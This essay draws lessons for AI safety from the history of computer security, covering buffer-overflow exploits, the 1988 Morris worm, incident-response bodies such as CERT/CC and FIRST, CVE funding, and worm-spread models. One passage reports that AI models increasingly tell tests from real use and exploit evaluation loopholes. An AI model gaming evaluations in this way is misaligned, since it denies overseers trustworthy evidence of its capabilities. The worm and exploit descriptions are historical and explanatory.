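# What computer security's experience with extreme risk offers AI safety: software monoculture, internet protocol repair and incident response

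## How computer security reasons about disasters that have not happened

Most computer security work deals with familiar losses such as theft and fraud. In November 1988, a self-copying program spread to thousands of machines on the early internet. Since then, security specialists have also had to think about failures larger than any they had seen, and to persuade governments and companies to prepare for them. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, now have a similar task, and some of them look to older fields for guidance.

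### A flaw and what people can do with it

Suppose hundreds of public libraries run a program that looks up a reader's loans when the reader types a name. The programmer set aside memory for 100 characters but forgot to check the name's length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the computer stores which instruction to carry out next. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone can use to make a system do what its owner does not want. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weak security procedures and internal controls, so the flaw need not be in the code.

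An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability, here an overlong name that carries hidden instructions and overwrites the computer's note so that the computer carries them out. A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, here a line that rejects any name over 100 characters. The patch takes minutes to write, but it protects only the libraries that install it. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human help. To turn the exploit into a worm, an attacker would write hidden instructions that make each captured computer search for other libraries with the same program and send them the same long name.

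Slayton and Clarke (2020), in *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of the people who respond to computer attacks, argue that even well-designed systems are too complex to be free of errors. Owners also keep adding and removing equipment and software, which introduces some vulnerabilities and removes others. Security therefore depends largely on people maintaining these systems.

The internet joins many independently run networks, and nobody commands them. *BGP in 2025*, a yearly survey of internet routing (Huston, 2026), counted about 77,900 of these networks at the start of 2026, of which some 11,400 carry traffic for others. They connect through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which each network uses to announce the internet addresses it can reach. When a router receives a new route, it compares it with those it already holds. If the new route is better, the router stores it and sends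 it to its neighbours, which repeat the process. No authoritative map of the whole internet exists, because the view differs from one network to the next. The protocol also has no means of curbing bad behaviour, and Huston describes an "extensive reliance on enlightened self-interest" among the operators.

According to Slayton and Clarke, the early internet protocols were designed for a small, trusted research community. By the time that trust broke down in the late 1980s, the protocols were built into working equipment and hard to revise. Computer owners and vendors also had weak incentives to improve security. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by a National Research Council expert committee, compared a carelessly run computer to a polluting factory in a crowded area, since its neighbours bear much of the harm. It also found that customers asked for little security, so vendors had few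 reasons to supply it. The committee could only recommend that users form emergency response teams and that a central store of incident data be set up.

### Accident and attack

Reliability engineers prepare for accidents such as worn-out parts and typing errors, while security specialists prepare for someone who studies the system and then picks the input and the moment that will do the most harm. In the mid-1990s, Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* described the first job as programming Murphy's computer, after the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, and the second as programming Satan's. Schneier's (2001) *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* describes an adversary who wants things to fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". Specialists use the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how someone could make a system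 fail.

The library program shows how much an attacker changes the probabilities. Suppose the exploit needs one particular run of twenty bytes, each of which can take 256 values. The chance that random noise would produce that run is 1 in 256^20, or about 1 in 10^48. An attacker who has worked out the twenty bytes sends them every time. Tests with random inputs estimate the chance of producing the run by accident, which has almost no bearing on the chance that an attacker will produce it.

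Anderson and Needham describe a case at one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to work at night while the central computer was busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where the cash machine could check it. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-writing machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and took the other person's money. He taught the trick to others, and after at least two criminal trials the bank moved to fully online checking. Honest customers could have used the system for decades without exposing the fault.

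Experts miss such faults too, and Needham had missed one himself. In 1978 he and his colleague Schroeder published a three-message method for two people on a network to confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then sends Bob's number back, again encrypted.

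The attack becomes possible if Alice ever opens a conversation with a dishonest third person, Charlie. He re-encrypts her first message for Bob and sends it on as though Alice were contacting Bob. Charlie cannot read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She takes it for Charlie's own answer, decrypts it and sends him the number inside, which he uses to complete the exchange with Bob in her name. Alice and Bob both follow the rules correctly, so neither sees anything wrong. Although the method has only three messages, nobody noticed the attack for seventeen years. Including the parties' names explicitly in the messages prevents it.

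Security also departs from ordinary reliability engineering because many systems can share one flaw. An engineer can use one pump as a spare for another from the same factory because the two wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Bellovin (2010), in a university lecture, described how a shared flaw disrupted the network of the American telephone company AT&T in January 1990. After a processor in one telephone switch failed, the switch went out of service, recovered, and sent neighbouring switches a message that it was back. The message triggered a bug in their processors, caused by one misplaced statement in the program. Any processor that then received two call attempts within a hundredth of a second crashed, and its backup took over and crashed in the same way. When the processors restarted, their switches sent out the same message, which set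 off more crashes.

The crash of the main processor and its backup was a *correlated failure*, in which systems tend to fail together because of a common cause. The spread from switch to switch was a *cascade failure*, which passes from one system to the next. A *monoculture* is a population of systems alike enough that one flaw affects most of them, and the more alike the systems are, the more likely they are to fail together. Having programmers write independent versions of a program only partly solves this problem. Bellovin (2016) warned students that these programmers often make the same mistake, either because they misunderstand the task in the same way or because they all work from the same faulty specification.

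The AT&T failure was an accident, and it shows how far the damage from a shared flaw can spread. An attacker who knew of the bug could have triggered it at the busiest hour of the year. A worm combines the dangers of a shared flaw and a deliberate attack, since someone has looked for the flaw on purpose and every machine that has it is a target.

### What a quiet record can show

Insurers can price fire insurance using past house fires because there are many of them and most are unrelated. Past losses are a poorer guide to the largest losses in computer security, because one flaw shared by many systems can cause a single loss bigger than everything previously recorded.

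Even without an opponent, a record free of disasters rules out less than people tend to think. Suppose a country has gone twenty years without a computer attack that shuts down its power supply, and the chance of one, p, is the same every year. The probability of twenty such years is (1 − p)^20, which is about 5 per cent if p is 14 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, twenty years without such an attack are therefore just about compatible with a yearly risk of one in seven.

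The assumption of a constant probability p also fails when there is an opponent. Attackers learn, and a hostile government may be able to attack but wait until a war to do so. Two witnesses made versions of this point to a US congressional subcommittee in April 2007, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Addressing the Nation's Cybersecurity Challenges* (2009). James Lewis, a policy researcher, noted that an intruder who can steal information can also plant software to set off in a crisis. Dan Geer, a security specialist who had trained as a biostatistician, attributed the risk to "sentient opponents" and told Congress never to mistake absence of evidence for evidence of absence. Defenders have to rely partly on conjecture. The National Academies' summary of *Computers at Risk* describes countermeasures based on experts' speculation about what attackers may do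 next.

This reasoning is sound, but it also suits anyone who wants to raise an alarm, because if a lack of incidents never counts against a warning, no record can refute one. Lewis told the subcommittee that past exaggeration about a problem that seemed intractable had helped to make people indifferent to it. Foreign spies were already routinely stealing from government networks, he said, while the disruption of services remained hypothetical.

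### Catastrophic risk from AI

AI safety researchers use "catastrophic risk" to mean harm far greater than that of ordinary accidents, but they disagree on how much greater. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) uses the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition, which covers events of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses, often of a kind that money does not measure. Posner put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of his scale.

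*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a far lower threshold. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The two thresholds differ by a factor of several thousand in lives, so it matters which one a writer means.

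Whichever definition one uses, it is hard for policymakers to know when to act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report also found that it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. This makes the problem more like defending against an adversary ("Satan's computer") than against accidental failure ("Murphy's computer"), because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the system can tell it is being tested.

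Some papers therefore look for precedents in past disasters. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) cites nuclear power, where engineers added safety devices to inherently weak reactor designs and seriously pursued inherently safe ones only after disasters such as Chernobyl in 1986. It advises against waiting for AI's "Chernobyl moment". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three technological disasters to argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. Lewis had similarly told Congress that federal agencies could meet every formal security requirement and remain vulnerable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also studies past disasters, criticises accident models that treat failure as random and recommends removing hazards from the structure of a system.

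These comparisons are useful, but they all start from disasters that had already happened. After 1986, nuclear engineers could point to a ruined reactor. Security specialists who warned of a national computer disaster had no such example, and in that respect their position was closer to that of AI safety researchers today. *Military AI Cyber Agents* criticizes AI safety researchers for mostly describing loss of control over AI in vague terms and from first principles. Some security warnings had the same problem, while others named a particular flaw in a particular protocol, and it is useful to know which kind people acted on.

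### Four questions about a past warning

Anyone who wants to learn from an old warning has four things to find out:

1. What did people warn of, and on what evidence?
2. What did anyone do about it?
3. What happened?
4. Does the outcome show that the warning was right, that the defence worked, or neither?

The evidence for a warning might be a working exploit, a mathematical model or a scenario that experts found plausible, and these deserve different amounts of trust. It also matters whether the warning included the disaster's size and date, because a prediction that some disaster will happen at some time is nearly impossible to get wrong.

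The last question is the hard one, because no disaster follows either a successful defence or a false alarm. Suppose an observer thinks a warning is equally likely to be sound or mistaken. If it is sound, a disaster will come within ten years with a probability of 80 per cent if nobody prepares and 10 per cent if people prepare well. If it is mistaken, no disaster will come. Ten quiet years without preparation should lower the observer's confidence in the warning from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent (0.2 / (0.2 + 1)). Ten quiet years with good preparation should lower it only to about 47 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 1)). In the second case the observer has learned almost nothing about whether the danger was real, and so cannot tell whether the defence prevented a disaster.

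A disaster is easier to interpret than the absence of one, but it still needs care because the harm may come by a different route from the one in the warning, or be a tenth of the size. When nothing happens, the best evidence comes from people who did not take the precaution and from attacks that the defence visibly stopped. If a worm erases the records of libraries that never installed the patch but spares those that did, the warning was right and the patch worked. If no worm comes, both groups keep their records and the patch remains untested by an attack.

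## The 1988 Internet worm and the response organisations that followed

In 1988 the internet was a research network of about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, laboratories and government agencies. Each site looked after its own machines, and the person in charge was often a researcher who did the job part-time. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm into this network. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had helped fight the worm, called it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

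### How the worm got in

Eichin and Rochlis (1989) took the program apart with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and described it in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. It was a worm, because it spread without human help, although they called it a virus. It could infect only Sun workstations and VAX minicomputers running a version of the Unix operating system descended from the one distributed by the University of California, Berkeley.

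The worm could enter a computer through sendmail, the program that handled electronic mail. In sendmail's debugging mode, a sender could address a message to a program instead of a person, and the receiving computer would run that program on the text of the message. The worm used this to deliver a short "grappling hook" program, which fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine. The worm could also enter through finger, a service that gave out information about a computer's users. Finger's programmer had forgotten to check the length of the request, the same mistake as in the library example.

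The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept every user's password, encrypted, in a file that any user could read. The worm encrypted its guesses and compared the results with the file, which left no trace in the security logs. It tried the user's name, the name doubled and the surname backwards, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the 24,474 words in the computer's spelling dictionary. A correct guess often gave the worm access to other machines too, because many computers accepted users from a list of trusted machines without asking for a password.

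The sendmail flaw was already known. Several people had told Berkeley that an earlier release of its Unix came with debugging mode switched on. The next release still had it on, and so did Sun's version. Managers at Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, had made a special effort to disable it, but Eichin and Rochlis doubted that many sites without the source code could have done the same. The warning was specific and based on good evidence, but most of the people who could have acted on it did nothing.

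### Why the machines slowed down

According to Slayton and Clarke, Morris intended the worm as a harmless experiment. He also tried to hide it. The worm ran under the name of a common Unix program, deleted its files and replaced its own process with a fresh one about every three minutes, so that no copy appeared to use much computing time. People noticed it because there were mistakes in the code meant to stop it from infecting the same machine repeatedly.

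A new copy of the worm was supposed to check whether another was already running on the machine. If it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, would quit. But a new copy skipped the check one time in seven. Even if everything else had worked, a machine that received 70 more copies would have kept about ten of them.

The rest of the code had faults too. When several copies arrived within a few seconds of one another, only one could listen for new ones, and the others kept running where later checks could not detect them. On a busy machine, copies often timed out before finishing the exchange that decided which would quit. Even a copy randomly chosen to quit kept running until it had gathered its lists of targets and tried the obvious passwords, plus ten dictionary words, on every account. The extra copies slowed the machine, which let still more copies survive. Each copy also looked for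 new machines to infect, so the worm spread faster than Morris had expected.

The worm wasted computing and staff time, but it destroyed no data and left behind no code that would do damage later. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites computer experts who thought that a slightly improved program could have erased files, or gone unnoticed for weeks while it altered them. The network's survival of a badly written experiment is therefore weak evidence of how it would have fared against someone who meant harm.

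### Two days of improvisation

By the early hours of Thursday the worm had reached Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and NASA's Ames Research Center. At 3:34 that morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists. He gave three steps that would stop the worm. One was a repair to finger, which, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, none of the defenders had yet identified as a way in. He later said he had not wanted to answer questions about how he knew.

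Hardly anyone saw the message in time. Many sites had shut down their mail because the worm was arriving by mail, and the warning sat for 20 hours at a relay that was offline for most of the crisis. It took another six hours to reach MIT. Turning off mail also cut people off from instructions for removing the worm, which could still get in by other routes.

Berkeley programmers posted a repair for sendmail before six on Thursday morning. Staff at Livermore installed it on one computer, reconnected the machine and saw the worm infect it again, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). At about eight, Ed Wang of Berkeley worked out how the finger attack operated and mailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. MIT's network staff found the same route that evening, when they noticed the worm running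 under an account that only finger used. Berkeley published a repair for finger that night.

Staff at MIT's statistics centre could not remove the worm because their machines kept reinfecting one another. They called Dan Geer, then a manager at Project Athena, who would testify to Congress nineteen years later about much larger attacks. Geer and a colleague went over and obtained copies of the program. Other MIT staff and students spent Thursday night translating a captured copy back into readable code, and finished at about five in the morning. Most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening, but GAO reported that some had still not reconnected their computers almost a month later.

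The people who stopped the worm mostly knew one another already. Eichin and Rochlis wrote that the "old boy network" had worked and that nobody could formalise it, but they also described its limits. Someone who needed the manager of a distant university's network at three in the morning had no reliable way to find a name and number. It was also hard to tell whether a patch came from the person named on it, or whether it contained a new attack. When the MIT group rang Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, the person who answered suspected a trick and never rang back, although they gave him a number he could check in a public directory.

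People outside the circle did worse. The Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site, and its researchers got conflicting advice about repairs and did not receive the first patch until Thursday evening. The military's network monitoring centre did not help spot the worm, because the worm's traffic looked like routine activity. MIT and Berkeley made the most progress; both had the source code and had never disconnected from the network.

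The defenders also had to decide how much to publish. The MIT group was willing to explain how the worm worked but withheld its reconstructed source code, since anybody could have added a destructive line or two and released it again while the holes were still open. A few days later a Purdue programmer posted a much rawer version of the code, and the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, pressed the university until it deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought this was misguided, because any infected site could have produced the same thing. They distinguished information that helps defenders understand an attack from information that saves an attacker most of the work, and security specialists still argue over how to separate the two.

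### The figure of 6,000 machines

Accounts of the worm usually say that it infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis were present when the figure originated, in a television crew's interview with two MIT officials on Thursday night. The officials said that the internet had about 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000. The 60,000 came from a presentation at a technical meeting the month before, and the 10 per cent was "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that 6,000 would be 10 per cent of 60,000, while others reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

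The calculation assumes that MIT was typical. GAO pointed out that the share of vulnerable machines varied between sites, and reports from that week support this. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which required every computer to have its own defences, found the worm on only one or two machines. No organisation was responsible for counting infections, so no official figure exists. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 computers were infected, or roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the internet.

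That range may be better, but it is also uncertain. In a message sent that week, Paul Flaherty of Stanford reported that the worm had got into most of the university's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was literally true, more than 1,250 machines were infected on one campus, which already exceeds the bottom of the Harvard researcher's range. Flaherty may have been guessing as well. The evidence supports an estimate of "thousands", or perhaps "a thousand or more", but nothing more exact.

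The cost is also uncertain, and the same Harvard researcher estimated it at anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because Livermore put its losses at $100,000 and Ames at $72,500, nearly all of it staff time.

Poor figures did not make the response mistaken, because the case for preparing rested on what people had seen for themselves. One program had disrupted many major research centres overnight, and nobody had known whom to call. But the poor figures do matter to anyone who uses the worm to judge how bad such events can be.

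### The first response team

On 8 November more than 75 researchers and officials met at the National Computer Security Center to review what had happened. Their 11 recommendations included a coordination centre reachable at any hour, a response team of specialists who could assemble quickly, and a way to check that a patch was genuine. They also wanted a bank of telephone lines to broadcast instructions if the network went down. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, noted that no software vendors had taken part. They thought many of the proposals were easy to agree with but unlikely to achieve much.

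The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the internet's main sponsor, acted on one proposal almost at once by setting up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Slayton and Clarke found that the founders began with only "a handshake agreement". The Defense Department announced the centre on 6 December 1988, and it received its first call that night. By the end of the first week its head, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time.

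Some of the early staff had no background in computer security. Mark Zajicek, an engineer who worked for Pethia, answered the telephone, wrote down the details and passed them to someone with the right technical knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw what the job involved, decided she could do it too, and later became a leader in helping other countries set up teams. The centre depended more on being easy to find and following procedures than on brilliant analysts. More than 100 outside specialists agreed to be on call for problems in their own areas.

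GAO listed three functions for the centre: coordinating the response to an emergency, handling information about vulnerabilities and their repairs, and encouraging sites to take precautions beforehand. The centre had no power to compel anyone, a limit that also matters to proposed AI response teams. Its officials knew that others would follow its advice only if they came to trust it. They expected to depend on DARPA's money for three to five years, until users valued the centre enough to find other funding.

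Two break-ins that autumn showed how much lay outside such a centre's control. In October 1988 Berkeley issued a patch for a flaw in FTPD, a program for transferring files. Intruders used the flaw in November and December to enter computers at Livermore and at MITRE, a non-profit research company. MITRE's managers had patched many of their machines but missed the one the intruders found. Livermore had patched its Berkeley machines and was waiting for another vendor to supply a patch for the rest. At both sites the intruders added hidden entrances that would still work after a patch fixed the original flaw.

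Vendors told GAO why patches were slow. One company sold several kinds of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so a single repair meant about 12 different patches. Each needed testing in case it introduced a new flaw, and sending one out to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. The company did not always know who its customers were. Publishing a patch also showed intruders where the flaw was, so system managers had to install the patch before intruders exploited it. GAO wanted a stronger body than CERT/CC to deal with these problems, and recommended that the President's science adviser set up a group of federal agencies to make security policy for the whole internet.

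### A second worm and the founding of FIRST

CERT/CC's founders meant it to be one response team among several. The internet was then one of several networks, which used different protocols and machines, and the centre's charter envisaged a separate team for each. The Department of Energy started its own team at Livermore in February 1989, and NASA and the armed services soon followed. CERT/CC and NIST held a workshop for such teams in the summer of 1989, and 79 people registered.

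In October 1989 a worm called WANK, short for Worms Against Nuclear Killers, infected computers around the world that used DECnet, a family of protocols separate from the internet's. It exploited poor passwords and badly protected accounts, weaknesses that many sites had not fixed after another DECnet worm exploited them the previous December. Specialists at several sites began to analyse WANK independently. According to Slayton and Clarke, small errors in these analyses kept the specialists from realising that they were all studying the same worm. Responders later concluded that they could have acted sooner if trusted people had been able to share what they knew.

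Victims of the 1988 worm had nobody to call. By the time of WANK there were several response teams, but they had no settled way of working together. According to FIRST's short history of its origins, the teams also had different purposes, funders and reporting rules, and differences in language, time zone and national conventions made coordination harder.

In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the CERT System. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies, and the only foreign member was the French part of a space-physics network. The name suggested an organisation run from Pittsburgh, so in 1992 the members changed it to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. In March 1993 only five of its 21 participating teams came from outside the United States, and all five were European.

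### How FIRST works

FIRST helps teams find one another and gives them some reason to believe what they hear. It does not command its members or fight attacks itself. Under its early rules, an existing member had to nominate each newcomer, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve. The applicant had to state whom it served, whom to contact, how it worked and how it protected its messages. By 1998 it also had to supply a public encryption key, so that other teams could send it confidential messages and check that messages in its name were genuine. This addressed a problem from 1988, when people had wondered whether the person on the telephone was really from MIT. Today, a team applying for full membership needs two sponsors, one of whom visits its premises.

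Members also need to know what they may do with the information they receive. A team that has found a vulnerability may want to warn a bank without alerting the bank's attackers. FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders put on messages to show how widely they may be shared. Red restricts a message to its individual recipients. Amber lets them share it with people who need to know in their own organisation and its clients, and a stricter version excludes the clients. Green allows it to circulate within the wider security community, and clear removes the limits. Recipients' only incentive to follow the labels is that they want to keep receiving messages. FIRST also maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10 so that teams in different countries can compare their priorities.

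The annual conference is open to the public. Members also hold smaller closed meetings through the year, and Slayton and Clarke suggest that these did more to build trust. Ken van Wyk, an early member of CERT/CC who organised the first one, recalled that people spoke more openly there and then went out to a local restaurant. Most attendees lived nearby, however, so trust grew fastest among members from the same area.

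### From personal trust to institutions

Slayton and Clarke's history is largely about what happened when this community grew too big for its members to know one another. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 42 from the United States and 13 from Europe. Companies had become the largest group, with 23. A task force worried that companies would struggle to cooperate with competitors or to share information they had promised customers they would keep secret. It also foresaw that maintaining trust in a more open organisation would be "a major challenge".

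New teams often formed for practical reasons. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. NASA contacted CERT/CC and the computing centre that ran the Danish network. The centre identified the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the police, and a Danish response team formed that summer. In 1992 hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA helped pay for Australia's network connection, so the universities feared losing research money if they did nothing. The Australian government refused to fund a response team, but the universities started one anyway.

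The Melissa virus of March 1999 tested these arrangements. CERT/CC took calls from countries as far apart as Qatar and New Zealand, and many teams republished its advice. FIRST took almost four days to collect reports from its members and work out what had happened worldwide. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, a founder of the German academic network's team, recalled that most of the global map was blank. In 1999, he and Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC argued that no single organisation could win the trust of every nation, and they wanted many teams coordinated at different scales. Others soon proposed a more powerful body, including a 2002 proposal for an internet centre for disease control.

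By then, responders had written down how a good team should behave. Under a 1998 technical standard, each team was expected to publish whom it served, what incidents it handled and how to reach it securely. CERT/CC published a handbook that year with advice on services and training. But a team could agree to all this and still mishandle confidential information, so responders needed some assurance that others would follow the rules. They tried to provide it in three ways.

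Response teams began to cooperate through regional forums. A European coordination service, EuroCERT, ran from 1997 to 1999 and closed after some national teams objected that it was too centralised and competed with them. A looser task force replaced it in 2000 and met three times a year. Teams in Asia and the Pacific founded APCERT in 2003. It took a more active part in handling incidents than the European group, partly because its members needed help translating one another's reports.

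Accreditation and training developed alongside the forums. In 2000 Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, who had helped found the Dutch academic team, launched Trusted Introducer, a service that checked for a fee whether a team met agreed standards. By 2006 it listed 92 teams as genuine and had accredited 48 of them. APCERT preferred a free scheme because its members differed so much in wealth. It admitted a new general member if nobody on its steering committee objected within seven days. European teams also wrote a two-day training course, because CERT/CC's materials were expensive and its course took three days. Participants soon asked for more time to get to know one another, and the organisers added a Friday evening social event.

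The most ambitious attempt was to have computers exchange incident reports automatically. Teams described incidents in different ways, so two reports of one attack could look like two attacks, as had happened with WANK. From 2000 a European group developed a common format called IODEF. As more people contributed, each added features, and Stikvoort mocked how much the format could describe. Two teams that followed the standard could still be unable to read each other's data unless they had first agreed in detail how to fill in the format. A pilot among accredited European teams worked because they had made such an agreement. IODEF became an internet standard in 2007, but different groups used it in different ways, and most sharing remained slow and between people who already trusted each other.

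Security advisories and patches circulated worldwide, and encryption let teams that had never met check who had sent a message, but forums, training and working data exchange stayed largely regional. Slayton and Clarke attribute this to the way people built them, through friendships among neighbours and money from regional bodies such as the European Commission, and reject the idea that maintenance is local by nature. Their archives and interviews with seventeen early leaders from the United States, Europe and Asia provide good evidence of how the institutions grew. They are less useful for judging how much harm the institutions prevented, because nobody measured how long incidents would have lasted without them.

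One episode suggests that such ties can survive political hostility. Hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites over historical grievances. In 2004 Chinese, Japanese and Korean response teams took part in a joint exercise, a year before their governments formally agreed that the teams should cooperate.

### Sanctions and the state of both bodies

Governments have since shown that they can break such ties. FIRST is incorporated in the United States and must obey US law. In 2019 it suspended the Chinese equipment maker Huawei because of US export restrictions, and in 2022 it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine brought new sanctions. Whatever the merits of the sanctions, worms can still spread to and from suspended countries, and the teams there may be the first to see one. West-Brown and Kossakowski's doubt about a single worldwide organisation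 also applies to a voluntary association if one country's law can decide who belongs.

FIRST nevertheless grew to more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries by 2025, with South American teams joining from 2002 and African teams from 2010. CERT/CC is still at the Software Engineering Institute, but its role is narrower than in 1988. The Department of Homeland Security set up a national team, US-CERT, in 2003, and the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later took over that work. CERT/CC now concentrates on vulnerabilities, and especially on their *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can fix a vulnerability before telling the public.

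### One catalogue, one funder

Response teams also need to know when they are talking about the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a unique number. Vendors can print this number on a patch, and response teams can quote it in a warning. MITRE has run the list since 1999. It has grown from 321 entries that year to more than 300,000 now, according to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026). In this respect, CVE succeeded where IODEF struggled. Its users need to agree on a name for a flaw, but they can describe an incident as they like.

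The CVE list's weakness was its funding, which comes from the US government through CISA. On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that the money would run out the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) reported that existing entries would stay online but that MITRE would add no new ones after 16 April. In a letter, MITRE's Yosry Barsoum warned that a break would damage national vulnerability databases, security products, incident response and critical infrastructure. CISA was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff at the time. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) recorded that the agency extended the contract late on 15 April.

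Barsoum's warning gave a specific date and cause, and the lapse would have happened if CISA had not acted. It is not known how much harm would have followed. Old entries would have remained usable, so problems would have built up gradually as researchers found new flaws that had no agreed number. Even so, a single unsigned extension had come within hours of halting a service that security teams throughout the world relied on. Many of those teams had good software and trained staff, but neither would have replaced the missing numbers.

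The extension lasted 11 months. According to an article on longform.social, CVE's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". ThreatBeat's *CVE program funding secured easing fears of repeat crisis* cites sources who believed that the list had moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. That would make another sudden lapse less likely, but the list would still depend on a single US government agency.

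A planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's responsibility for the cyber vulnerability program into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could keep the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). CERT/CC had started with an informal agreement and could change its work freely. Legislators now have to decide how much of that freedom to give up for dependable funding.

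The number of entries is rising steeply, and attention has turned to their quality. In September 2026 CISA published a plan for improving the data, but outside experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) were sceptical. The plan did not deal with software identifiers, the standard product names that let a company automatically match entries to the programs it owns. CISA had also not released the baseline measurements needed to show whether the data was improving. A month later Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had led the agency's vulnerability response work, announced that she was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). In late November, *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) was still examining what the agency's new framework would mean for businesses that use the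 list.

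## Worst-case worm models and the call for an internet disease-control centre

The response teams founded after 1988 needed hours to learn of an attack, analyse it and warn one another. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 360,000 computers in under 14 hours. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver studied it and concluded in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) that a better-designed worm would leave the teams no time to do any of this. They set out the mathematics behind that conclusion and called for a new institution modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

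### The logistic model

Code Red exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft's web server software. The first version appeared on 13 July but infected few machines, because a bug made every copy work through the same lists of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and had reached most of the vulnerable servers by midnight UTC, when it shut down as its author had planned.

Suppose N computers have the flaw and the worm has reached a share i of them. Early in the outbreak, each infected computer finds and infects K others per hour. Later, some of the vulnerable computers it finds already carry the worm, so it infects only K·(1 − i) new ones per hour. In a short time dt, the N·i infected computers together add N·i·K·(1 − i)·dt. Dividing by N gives the growth of the infected share:

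di/dt = K·i·(1 − i)

This is the logistic equation, long familiar from the study of epidemics. To solve it, move everything containing i to the left, which gives di/(i(1 − i)) = K·dt. The left side equals di/i + di/(1 − i), so integrating both sides gives ln(i/(1 − i)) = K(t − T), where T is the moment at which the worm has reached half the vulnerable machines. Rearranging,

i = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

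The ratio of infected to uninfected machines, i/(1 − i), therefore grows by the same factor every hour throughout the outbreak. The infected share, i, grows exponentially at first, then levels off as the worm runs out of uninfected machines.

Nobody could count the infected machines directly, but each one probed addresses at random, so the number of probes reaching any single site was proportional to the number of infected machines worldwide. Staniford and his colleagues used hourly records of probes from the Chemical Abstracts Service, which indexes chemistry research, and found that K = 1.8 per hour fitted them well.

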